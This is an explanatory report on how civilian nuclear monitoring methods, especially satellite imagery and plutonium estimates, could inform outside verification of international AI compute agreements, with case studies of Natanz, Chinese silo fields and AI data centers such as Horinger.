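# What Civilian Nuclear Monitoring Suggests for Civil-Society Verification of AI Agreements

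## Civilian nuclear monitoring and the proposed AI agreements

Civilian nuclear monitoring is the work of people outside government who collect and publish evidence about states' nuclear programs. A civilian monitor may be a university center, a think tank or a single analyst who buys commercial satellite images. Most of the work is open-source analysis, the study of information that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as images, permits, company filings, trade records and news. Civilian monitoring developed alongside a much larger official effort, in which states and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organization in the United Nations system, check whether governments keep their nuclear agreements. Verification is the general term for gathering and judging such evidence.

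Researchers and some governments are discussing agreements to limit artificial intelligence, and any state that signs one will want to know whether the others comply. Nuclear monitoring is an obvious source of methods because it has been developed over more than fifty years. How much of it people outside government could use depends partly on what they could look for under an AI agreement.

### What nuclear verification checks

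Nuclear agreements restrict material, facilities, tests and weapons. Inspectors concentrate on the fissile material a bomb needs, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that they do so because making this material is the hardest step toward a weapon, and because both metals are rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track. However, civil industry uses the same equipment. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can be rearranged to enrich it for bombs, and every uranium-fueled reactor produces some plutonium.

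Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them and accept IAEA safeguards. These are the accounting, inspections and sensors the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each state declares how much material it has and where. Inspectors then count and weigh items, take samples, seal containers, install cameras and compare buildings with their floor plans. Even a false declaration is useful, because it commits a government to details that others can disprove. For example, Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration.

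Secret facilities are harder to monitor. The standard safeguards agreements gave the IAEA little power to look for them, and Iraq took advantage of this by running a weapons program in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The program came to light only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. States responded with the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that many but not all states have accepted. It lets inspectors visit nearly any location in a country and wipe surfaces to collect particles of nuclear material.

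An international network of about 300 stations monitors for nuclear tests by measuring the waves that an explosion sends out and sampling the air for radioactive particles. It detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) checked each other's nuclear weapons, at first using only national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection. Later treaties, up to New START, whose term ended in February 2026, added data exchanges and on-site inspections.

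Civilian monitors have no formal part in any of this. The better-known groups include the Institute for Science and International Security, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the Federation of American Scientists, the International Panel on Fissile Materials, 38 North and the Open Nuclear Network. They contribute mainly by making evidence public. An intelligence agency can rarely show its evidence, whereas a group that publishes a dated commercial satellite image lets other governments, journalists and rival analysts check its interpretation.

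They should not get credit for more than that without good evidence. Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. Tips from intelligence agencies wholly or mainly prompted the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and in Iraq the IAEA was working with special powers after the war. None of Baker's four cases began with a civilian discovery. The sample is small, and the first investigations in all four states predate today's cheap, frequent satellite images. Still, the pattern suggests that outsiders more often add detail and public pressure than find the site.

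### Why most proposed AI limits count computation

A modern AI model is a set of billions to trillions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers find those numbers by training, in which computers process a huge body of text or other data, measure the error in the model's predictions, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. Both training and inference need specialized chips, thousands of them for the largest models, in data centers with heavy electricity supply and cooling. A site's IT power is the power its computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other overhead, and it gives a rough estimate of how many chips are inside.

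Compute is the quantity of calculation used to train or run a model, or the capacity to perform it. The unit for training is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the rate. In outline:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running

Analysts often convert mixed stocks of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match them. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in the number format commonly used for training. If a developer gets 40% of that, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 H100s for ninety days.

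A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an agreement's rule applies. The case for such thresholds is mostly practical. AI advances through better algorithms and data as well as more chips, but algorithms and data are easy to copy and hard to track. Chips are physical objects, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that advanced chips are expensive, specialized and made by a concentrated supply chain. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium for similar reasons.

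Compute is only a proxy for the capabilities that worry people. Algorithms become more efficient, so a fixed compute threshold permits more capable models each year. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proving a model was trained with fewer than a given number of operations does not show that the limit was sensible.

### Current agreements

No AI agreement that governments or companies had reached by early December 2026 caps the compute used in a training run. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI) dates from 29 September 2026 and is voluntary, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The one-page accord calls for internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that tracks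 whether problems get fixed at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. On 3 December, the administration and the companies agreed to deadlines of 31 December 2026 for an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

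A civilian monitor can check whether a company names an auditor on time, but would find it much harder to establish whether the auditor sees anything important. Monitors also have less official testing to compare with than before. The small US government center that evaluates AI models has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

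In September the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain always under human control, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said the next day that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a promise has no obvious signature, the monitors' word for a feature, observable from outside, that indicates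 a particular activity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a text in Paris on 9 November that supports independent assessments and better incident reporting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French communiqué. One provision, which would put non-sensitive evaluation results in a public directory, could still help outsiders. The UN General Assembly holds an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December to prepare for a larger dialogue in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

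The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and impose fines. The threshold does not limit how much compute a developer may use, and applying it depends on the developer's own count.

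### Proposed limits

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted the full text of a treaty. They believe that AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction, and they want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress toward it. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that two models already in circulation in 2025 exceeded. DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B roughly 5 × 10^24. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and training below 10^22 FLOP would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

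At 40% of peak, 16 H100s need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only eighteen days to reach 10^22. The chip rule therefore protects the higher threshold well but barely protects the lower one. Crossing the higher threshold in ninety days would take about 320 H100s, or forty eight-chip servers, which could fit in one large room. A monitor checking this treaty would be looking for something far smaller than the campuses that AI companies now build.

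Other proposals limit different quantities. AI Futures, a forecasting group, has published plans that limit shares of compute. These plans often hold research to less than 20% of compute, according to *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He gave neither a figure nor a date, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026). A perplexity limit would follow capability more closely than a FLOP count does, but it would be nearly useless to anyone outside the company, because measuring the perplexity of an unreleased model requires access to the model.

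### Four questions about any site

A civilian monitor can put the same questions to a nuclear site and to a computing site.

| Question | Nuclear program | AI program |
|---|---|---|
| Where is it? | Mines, enrichment plants, reactors, test sites | Data centers and smaller clusters of chips |
| How large is it? | Fissile material it could produce in a year | Number of chips, IT power, FLOP/s |
| Who uses it? | The operator, and any military body behind it | The owner, and customers who rent the chips |
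| What is it for? | Reactor fuel or weapons material | Training or inference, and of which model |

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) name unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs as two violations that verifiers of an AI agreement would have to detect. A data center's location and size provide much of the evidence needed to judge whether it is unauthorized, especially if it is undeclared, meaning that a party should have reported it but did not. Outsiders already work on determining both. For example, the research organization Epoch AI publishes a database of large data centers with their estimated power.

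Detecting an unauthorized training run requires evidence of how chips are being used, and there is less of that evidence. A nuclear inspector can learn a plant's purpose from a few particles on a cloth, but a data center training a forbidden model may look exactly the same from above as one answering customers' questions. The user may also be in another country. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, Global Times reported, and such rules would be unnecessary if people could not use a data center from abroad.

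### Baker's comparison and what later work changed

Baker made the first close study of nuclear verification as a model for AI treaties, working mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. The study covers nonproliferation treaties, US-Soviet and US-Russian arms limits, and test bans. In each group, the strongest widely used system has had no known major failure, though weaker earlier systems did fail, as in Iraq. This record would not include violations that stayed hidden, and few states are known to have attempted a serious one.

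Civilian nuclear technology and AI have substantial similarities. In both, facilities and equipment can be used for permitted or forbidden purposes, and they hold commercial and state secrets even when the owner complies. AI rules would have to bind companies as well as governments, and inspectors might face a powerful state determined to deceive them. Accounting for chips could serve the same purpose as accounting for uranium does now.

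Several differences make nuclear agreements easier to reach or verify than AI agreements. Everyone had seen what a nuclear weapon does before the negotiations began, whereas some AI risks were still speculative in 2023. Uranium enrichment releases particles that inspectors can detect by sampling, and AI has no obvious equivalent. Inspectors verifying an AI agreement may also have to judge what software did on a machine, which nuclear inspectors never had to do. However, makers of advanced chips are fewer and more concentrated than sources of uranium, which favors AI verification. Baker left open how many sites inspectors would need to visit and how much secret information they would need to see.

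Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying rules on very compute-intensive AI development, provided that engineers develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them, and that states set up a limited inspection system early so they can strengthen it later. IAEA safeguards grew this way, from research reactors to all declared facilities and then to undeclared ones. Baker calls a difficulty manageable if some nuclear system faced one at least as great, was adopted and worked. Because this test takes the difficulties one at a time, it does not show that any single nuclear system faced all of them at once, as an AI treaty might have to.

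Baker's argument also assumes inspectors with access and chips with built-in mechanisms such as tamper-evident logs, and a civilian monitor has neither. Wasil and colleagues later described a wider range of methods. Five of their ten need no consent from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They wrote with governments in mind, but civilians can do some of this too, and the paper cites the Open Nuclear Network's images of China's Lop Nur test site as a precedent. It also describes a way to evade each method, such as putting a data center underground or buying chips through shell companies. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) draws on past cooperation between the two leading powers to explore what they could verify and where the limits lie.

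Baker himself made the largest revision. He and his colleagues replaced reliance on chip mechanisms with six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They treat satellite images and open-source information as "less robust" supplements to these layers. That ranking is fair for a finished system with inspectors on site. But they also expect states to be able to get around the chip, network and sensor layers until research makes substantial progress, and an agreement signed before then would have to rely more on people and on evidence from outside.

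## Satellite images of nuclear sites and AI data centers

Civilian nuclear monitors are best known for using satellite images as outside evidence. Companies such as Planet Labs, Airbus and Vantor photograph the Earth from orbit and sell the images to almost anyone, with occasional restrictions. What an analyst can see depends mainly on resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten meters, which is enough to see that someone has cleared a field or put up a large building. At 30 centimeters, an analyst can count the fans on a cooling unit. Recent images at that resolution cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study of how well such images reveal activity at data centers.

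Analysts usually need more than the images, and two well-known nuclear cases differ a good deal in what else they needed.

### Natanz in 2002

On 14 August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington and accused Iran of secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The group said front companies were buying the equipment, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). The group described Natanz as a plant for making reactor fuel.

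Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security used the exile group's rough location to search the archive of the satellite company DigitalGlobe and found an image of Natanz from 16 September. They published it in December and disagreed with the exiles about the site's purpose. The Institute for Science and International Security (2002) thought a fuel fabrication plant was unlikely and an enrichment plant was possible, most likely one that used gas centrifuges. This correction was important because an enrichment plant, unlike a fuel fabrication plant, can make material for a bomb.

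The institute identified a heavy water plant at Arak by photo interpretation, but for Natanz it cited the image and unnamed "other sources". Readers could check that a large complex existed there, but they had to take part of the argument about its purpose on trust.

Once analysts knew the plant's purpose, they could estimate its capacity. Albright and Hinderstein (2003), in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, compared the September image with one from the following February and measured two underground halls, each about 190 by 170 meters. They put the combined area at about 60,000 square meters, allowed roughly one square meter per centrifuge, and estimated that the halls could hold about 50,000 machines. If each machine did up to 5 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year, the plant could do up to 250,000. About 10,000 a year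 would be enough for three nuclear weapons. The plant was therefore much larger than a weapons program needed, which fitted Iran's statement that it wanted fuel for power stations, but a small share of its capacity would have been enough for bombs.

Iran had by then declared the plant to the IAEA for the first time, during the director general's visit on 21 and 22 February 2003. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) gives the planned capacity as over 50,000 centrifuges. The match with Albright and Hinderstein's estimate is encouraging, but it is not a blind test, because they published three weeks after the visit and used other information besides the images.

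The exiles probably did not discover Natanz either. The nuclear analyst Jeffrey Lewis set out the chronology in *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), a post on Arms Control Wonk, the blog he founded. He relies on the journalist Mark Hibbs, who reported in December 2002 that US intelligence analysts had suspected an enrichment plant there for about a year and that the IAEA had received the coordinates about six months earlier. IAEA staff then looked at commercial images. Lewis believes that someone leaked the information to the exiles, who got the details wrong. He has no direct evidence of the leak, but if Hibbs is right about the dates, the agency knew about the site before the exiles' press conference.

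The civilians added a correct public account of the plant's purpose. Lewis credits Corey Hinderstein with being the first to publicly identify it as a centrifuge plant. Officials were saying much less. In August, the State Department had declined to comment on the exiles' claims because they involved intelligence, according to the Arms Control Association.

Building Natanz in secret did not clearly breach Iran's safeguards agreement. The rules then in force required Iran to give the IAEA design information 180 days before nuclear material entered a new facility, and the agency had no sign that any had entered Natanz. The breaches that the IAEA listed in June 2003 mostly concerned uranium that Iran had imported in 1991 and never reported. The supplier state had recently confirmed the import, which satellites could not have photographed. Within days of the February visit, Iran accepted a stricter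 rule that required it to tell the IAEA as soon as it decided to build a facility. The timing of declarations also matters for AI agreements, because satellite images are most useful during construction. An image of an undeclared building site is evidence of a violation if states must declare data centers before work starts, but only a reason to ask questions if they need only declare them before switching them on.

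### The Chinese silo fields in 2021

An analyst found China's new missile silos by recognizing a type of shelter already seen at another site. In 2019 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found a missile training area near Jilantai, in northern China, where crews worked on silos under large shelters, with silo components visible outside. In 2021 Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at the James Martin Center, spotted the same kind of shelter in the desert near Yumen, hundreds of kilometers away. In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth counted 120 silos under construction for intercontinental missiles. The silos were about 3 kilometers apart across some 700 square miles, and trenches connected them in groups of ten to what may be launch control centers.

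A typical high-resolution satellite image covers about 30 square miles, so an analyst would need more than twenty to cover Yumen and would have to know where to point the satellite. Planet's small satellites photograph wide areas almost daily at a resolution of 3 meters, which is too coarse to show a silo hatch but good enough to show an inflatable dome covering about 4,000 square meters. Lewis and Eveleth think they could not have found and described the silo field without Planet's images.

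Others could now look for the same thing. In July, the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* reported domes over at least 14 silos near Hami and cleared ground for another 19. Only these 33 were under way, so the estimate of about 110 silos at Hami depended on the layout of the whole site. In August, a US Air Force institute publicized a third field, near Ordos, with at least 29 silos under construction and domes over 13 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*.

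Kristensen and Korda (2021) noted that some people had suggested the structures were wind turbines. Wind farms also form regular grids in open country. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* describes Chinese sites with a similar pattern but closer spacing, which sharper images showed to be wind farms with much smaller structures and no domes. SpaceNews reported that Lewis went back through a year of radar images from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites and concluded that China was building both silos and wind turbines, presumably to power the silos.

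The best evidence came after crews removed the shelters. They had taken down more than 40 by late 2021, and new images of Yumen showed what looked like silo hatches on raised mounds, with wide access roads for missile trucks. US officials had also appeared to confirm the finding. The federation's analysts still wrote "suspected" and "apparent", because China had neither confirmed nor denied the finding and they worried about confirmation bias.

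Analysts could count the silos but still did not know how many missiles China would have. The United States once planned to hide 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters so that the Soviet Union could not target them all. Lewis strongly leans toward thinking China is doing something similar, and Eveleth is neutral. Analysts of data centers have a similar problem, because they can count buildings without knowing how many chips are inside.

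Analysts did not identify an unfamiliar kind of facility from images alone in either case. At Natanz, they had a location and confidential sources, and inspectors later visited the site. In China, they already knew the design, saw its distinctive shape repeated over a hundred times, and waited until the covers were removed.

### How to recognize an AI data center

Epoch AI, whose database is the main public example of this work on data centers, also tends to start with a tip, which may come from a company announcement, a news story, another database or social media. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example from Mississippi. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, the researchers scanned images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings on it with a known Amazon data center in Indiana. This is the Yumen method applied to a smaller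 area, which the news story had identified.

A large data center is a big building with a flat, pale roof, and so is a warehouse. Three signatures together distinguish it:

- Cooling equipment stands on the roof or around the walls, usually as rows of boxes with fans on top.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, form rows of plain rectangular containers beside the building. They have no visible fans, and exhaust stacks may stick up from them.
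- A substation connects the site to the electricity grid. In the United States it is usually an open gray lot full of metal frames and transformers. In China a building often covers it, and in the United Arab Emirates it may be indoors because of the heat.

Local permits provide some of the information missing from satellite images. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need air quality permits, and the applications list the number and power of the generators. Operators used to install enough generators to power the whole site, but at the largest AI data centers, backup capacity is increasingly much smaller than the peak load. An analyst who relied on the permit alone would underestimate the peak power demand of those sites.

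### From fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a data center needs cooling equipment roughly in proportion to its computing equipment. Epoch can therefore estimate from the cooling equipment how much computing a building can hold. Its method has six steps.

1. Identify the type of cooling, count the units, and count and measure their fans.
2. Estimate the heat each unit can remove. Epoch derived the relationship between fans and capacity from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
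3. Convert the total to IT power:

   IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

   The overhead is there because power supplies and lighting give off heat too.
4. Infer the type of chip. If nobody has disclosed it, Epoch looks at which chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened.
5. Estimate the number of chips:

   number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other equipment)

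The other equipment includes memory, networking and ordinary processors. For servers that do not use Nvidia chips, Epoch sets this overhead at 1.74.
6. Multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each, and divide the result by the speed of an H100.

Suppose the first three steps give 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power and the chips draw 1,000 watts each. An overhead factor of 1.74 raises that to 1,740 watts per chip, so the building can hold about 57,000 chips. If each is twice as fast as an H100, the site has about 115,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch compares chips in 8-bit arithmetic, which it believes most of the largest training runs now use. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit rate.

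Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, offers a check on the cooling estimate. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch's model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, 3 gallons per minute corresponds to one cooling ton, which is 4,396 watts:

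144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. This is good evidence that Epoch can turn a count of fans into a cooling capacity, at least for this type of tower, but it isn't evidence about the chips inside the data center.

Most estimates will be less accurate. Based on manufacturers' specifications, actual cooling capacity could be half or double what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice, Epoch has found smaller errors. Its estimates were almost exactly right in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, and were between 77% and 118% of the reference value where it had some other figure to compare with. However, Epoch tuned the model partly on those same reference values, so the comparison is weaker evidence of accuracy than a test on new sites would be. Overall, Epoch expects its estimates of IT power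 to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For a site estimated at 100 MW, that is a range of roughly 70 to 140 MW.

These ranges are less useful if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch applied its model for evaporative cooling towers to what turned out to be air-cooled condensers, and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A smaller error, such as a doubling of the estimate, could easily have gone unnoticed, especially in a country where there are no permits to compare it with. For some buildings, the model can't produce an estimate at all. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

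### The objection about chips

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the hardware behind AI, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. As the Federation of American Scientists' data center study summarizes their case, images do not readily reveal how many chips a site has, what type they are, or how much power they use. The study, written by a trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch's database, concedes that images cannot show hardware inside a building, but argues that images are still valuable for independently checking construction and visible equipment and for roughly estimating capacity.

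This reply narrows the claim more than it rebuts the objection. Epoch AI's results since 2024 suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power, at least about the capacity of large sites with visible cooling, but their objection still looks right for chips. The figures Epoch publishes for some sites show how much depends on the type of chip.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
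|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Omaha, Nebraska | Google | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Horinger, China | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

A megawatt at Abilene supports about two and a half times as much computing as a megawatt at Horinger. This difference is larger than the usual error in the power estimate, and nearly all of it comes from information about chips that isn't in any image. Computing per megawatt also changes over time. The record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record power has doubled every ten, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An analyst who used last year's ratio of computing to power would underestimate computing at the newest sites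 by about 30%.

An operator could mislead monitors by installing newer chips than they thought it had. A state under export controls might have a particular reason to do so. Monitors would then need evidence from the supply chain, because the cooling equipment could look unchanged.

Images taken during construction can help a little. An analyst may be able to see from the foundations how many rows of racks the builders have planned, but only in the months before the roof goes on.

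### Horinger

Huawei's site at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, shows what outsiders can learn about a data center in a less open country. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the site from October 2023, when crews began clearing land in three zones. Only two of the three zones later acquired the heavy cooling that suggests AI work.

Epoch counts the first building as operational from 11 June 2025, partly because a satellite image showed colored smears on some of its cooling fans. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so moving blades leave colored traces. In March 2026, condensed water vapor appeared to be rising from some of the cooling towers, which suggested they were still running. A second building had just gained its cooling towers, but they showed no vapor and a crane still stood over the roof, so Epoch waited to count it as operational. By May,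 its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. A third building was operational by 18 August, bringing the site to 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

Spinning fans are decent evidence that something inside is producing heat, but they do not show how full the building is. For the next building under construction, Epoch combines a reported capacity of 100,000 chips with a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for racks in the area. Its projection of 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028 therefore depends a good deal on written Chinese sources.

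Epoch estimates that Horinger has 18% of the IT power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center by computing capacity, but only 7% of its computing capacity. The 7% figure can't be measured from satellite images alone, because it also depends on Epoch's assumptions about Huawei's chips. If the chips at Horinger were better than Epoch assumes, the site would have more computing capacity but look the same in the images.

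### Ajman and Memphis

Outsiders have also used images to check companies' statements. Khazna Data Centers announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this, according to the Federation of American Scientists' study. On 21 April 2025, the company said that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows large stretches of bare ground where the foundations were unfinished, and later images suggest that the steel was only nearing completion in August.

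The gap of about four months seems too long to be explained either by the image being eighteen days older than the statement or by Khazna having meant something narrower by "steel structures", a possibility noted in the study. Khazna had first promised to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but its April statement gave December 2026 for the initial phase, a date that fits the images much better.

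The study examines whether Elon Musk's company xAI had too many gas turbines at its first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. It says that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, and that aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. The study calls this a clear violation, but photographs alone cannot establish that, because legality also depends on which turbines were running and how the rules treat temporary equipment. The study quotes neither xAI nor the air quality regulator on those points. It reports that xAI began dismantling the extra turbines after public complaints, and obtained approval for 15 permanent ones in July 2025. A satellite image from 19 October shows 12, which is within the limit.

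The photographs that started the dispute were taken from an airplane that flew over Memphis to get them. Monitors could not make such a flight over Inner Mongolia, but the study's author thinks a sharp satellite image would also have been enough to count the Memphis turbines.

Ajman and Memphis each involved a specific public commitment, a date in Ajman and a number in Memphis, that outsiders could compare with a satellite image. An AI agreement under which states declare the location, power and opening date of each large data center would give monitors many more such commitments to test. The comparison with Ajman is imperfect because Khazna seems to have exaggerated its progress, as a company does to impress investors and customers. A state that broke a limit on AI would work to make its sites look unfinished or smaller than they were.

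### How much of the world's computing is visible

Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025 with 13 sites in the United States. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that these sites held about 15% of all AI computing capacity delivered to customers by then. By November 2026 the database had 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW, and Epoch estimated that it covered 45% of global AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%.

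Epoch chooses which sites to study, favoring large and recent ones, and most of the sites it leaves out are probably not secret, so 45% is not the chance that a monitor would detect a given data center. The figure also doesn't show that Epoch could find a site whose owner was trying to hide it, since most of the owners in the database announced their projects, applied for permits, or both. Sites under 100 MW, which could add up to a lot of computing, are harder to find, and concealed ones are harder still.

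The federation's study casts doubt on whether analysts could search a whole country for data centers, as Eveleth searched for silos. According to the study, the buildings may be too generic to identify without knowing roughly where they are, and automated detection is mostly conceptual for now. Data centers also require sharper images. The shelters at Yumen were recognizable at 3 meters, but an analyst needs a resolution of about 50 centimeters or better to make out the features of a data center. At $15 per square kilometer, the lowest price in the study, imaging all of China once would cost roughly $140 million. It would be more realistic to look for large new buildings near power lines in cheaper images, then buy sharp ones only for the likely candidates. This might work for the largest campuses, but nobody has yet demonstrated it on the scale of a country.

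### How distinctive each kind of site is

A missile silo has essentially one purpose, so a monitor who identifies one learns most of what they want to know. An enrichment plant's purpose is harder to determine from an image. The exiles got it wrong at Natanz, and the analysts who corrected them needed other evidence as well. Even so, only about ten countries could build such a plant at the time, so once its purpose was clear, a single undeclared site was a matter for the IAEA.

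Large AI data centers are easier to recognize than enrichment plants because they have to get rid of so much heat. But they are also legal and increasingly common, so finding one is not alarming in itself, and its fans and generators don't show which company's model is running inside. Epoch's entry for Omaha, for example, marks the listed user, Google DeepMind, as speculative, even though the building's owner is known. AI monitors therefore have the advantage in estimating the size of a known site, but nuclear monitors can infer more from discovering a new one.

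Thermal images may improve estimates of a site's activity. A thermal sensor records heat rather than sunlight, so it works at night and could show whether a finished building is running. The British company SatVu launched its second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The federation's author thinks heat from roofs, chillers and substations would probably be visible at that resolution. According to DataCentreNews UK, SatVu says a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. If SatVu achieves this, monitors could follow a site's activity through the day and would depend less on smeared fans and parked cars.

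Repeated heat readings might even hint at how an operator is using a site, since customers' demand for AI services rises and falls during the day, while a long training run uses power more steadily. An operator could make this difference harder to see by running both kinds of work together. Heat also does not identify the type of computation, since cryptocurrency mining produces it too. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that one of the images SatVu has used to advertise the technique to investors interested in data centers shows a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas.

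## Estimating fissile material stocks and AI training compute

Satellite images can give monitors a fair idea of how much a site could produce, but verifying an agreement often requires actual totals, such as how much plutonium a state has made or how much compute a developer has used. To estimate these from capacity, an outsider has to find out how intensively a site operated and for how long.

### Plutonium from reactor heat

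A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, which also releases neutrons. Uranium-238, the common form of the metal, absorbs some of these neutrons and turns into plutonium. A given type of reactor therefore makes a fairly steady amount of plutonium per unit of heat. In a *Science & Global Security* article about a North Korean research reactor, Dreicer explains that an analyst who lacks details of the fuel can still estimate plutonium production from the reactor's thermal power and how much of the time it ran.

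The best-known application is to North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon, which began operating in 1986. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, gives this formula for reactors of its type, which use gas for cooling and graphite to slow the neutrons:

plutonium per year (kg) = thermal power (MW) × capacity factor × 365 days × 0.0009

The capacity factor is the reactor's actual heat output for the year divided by what it would have produced at full power all year. The last number means 0.9 grams of weapons-grade plutonium per megawatt-day, and it can vary by up to 10% with the exact mix of plutonium isotopes. For a 25 MW reactor at 80% of capacity:

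25 × 0.8 × 365 × 0.0009 ≈ 6.6 kg a year

*Estimating Potential Tritium and Plutonium Production* (2024) gives a similar figure for the reactor, up to 6 kg a year.

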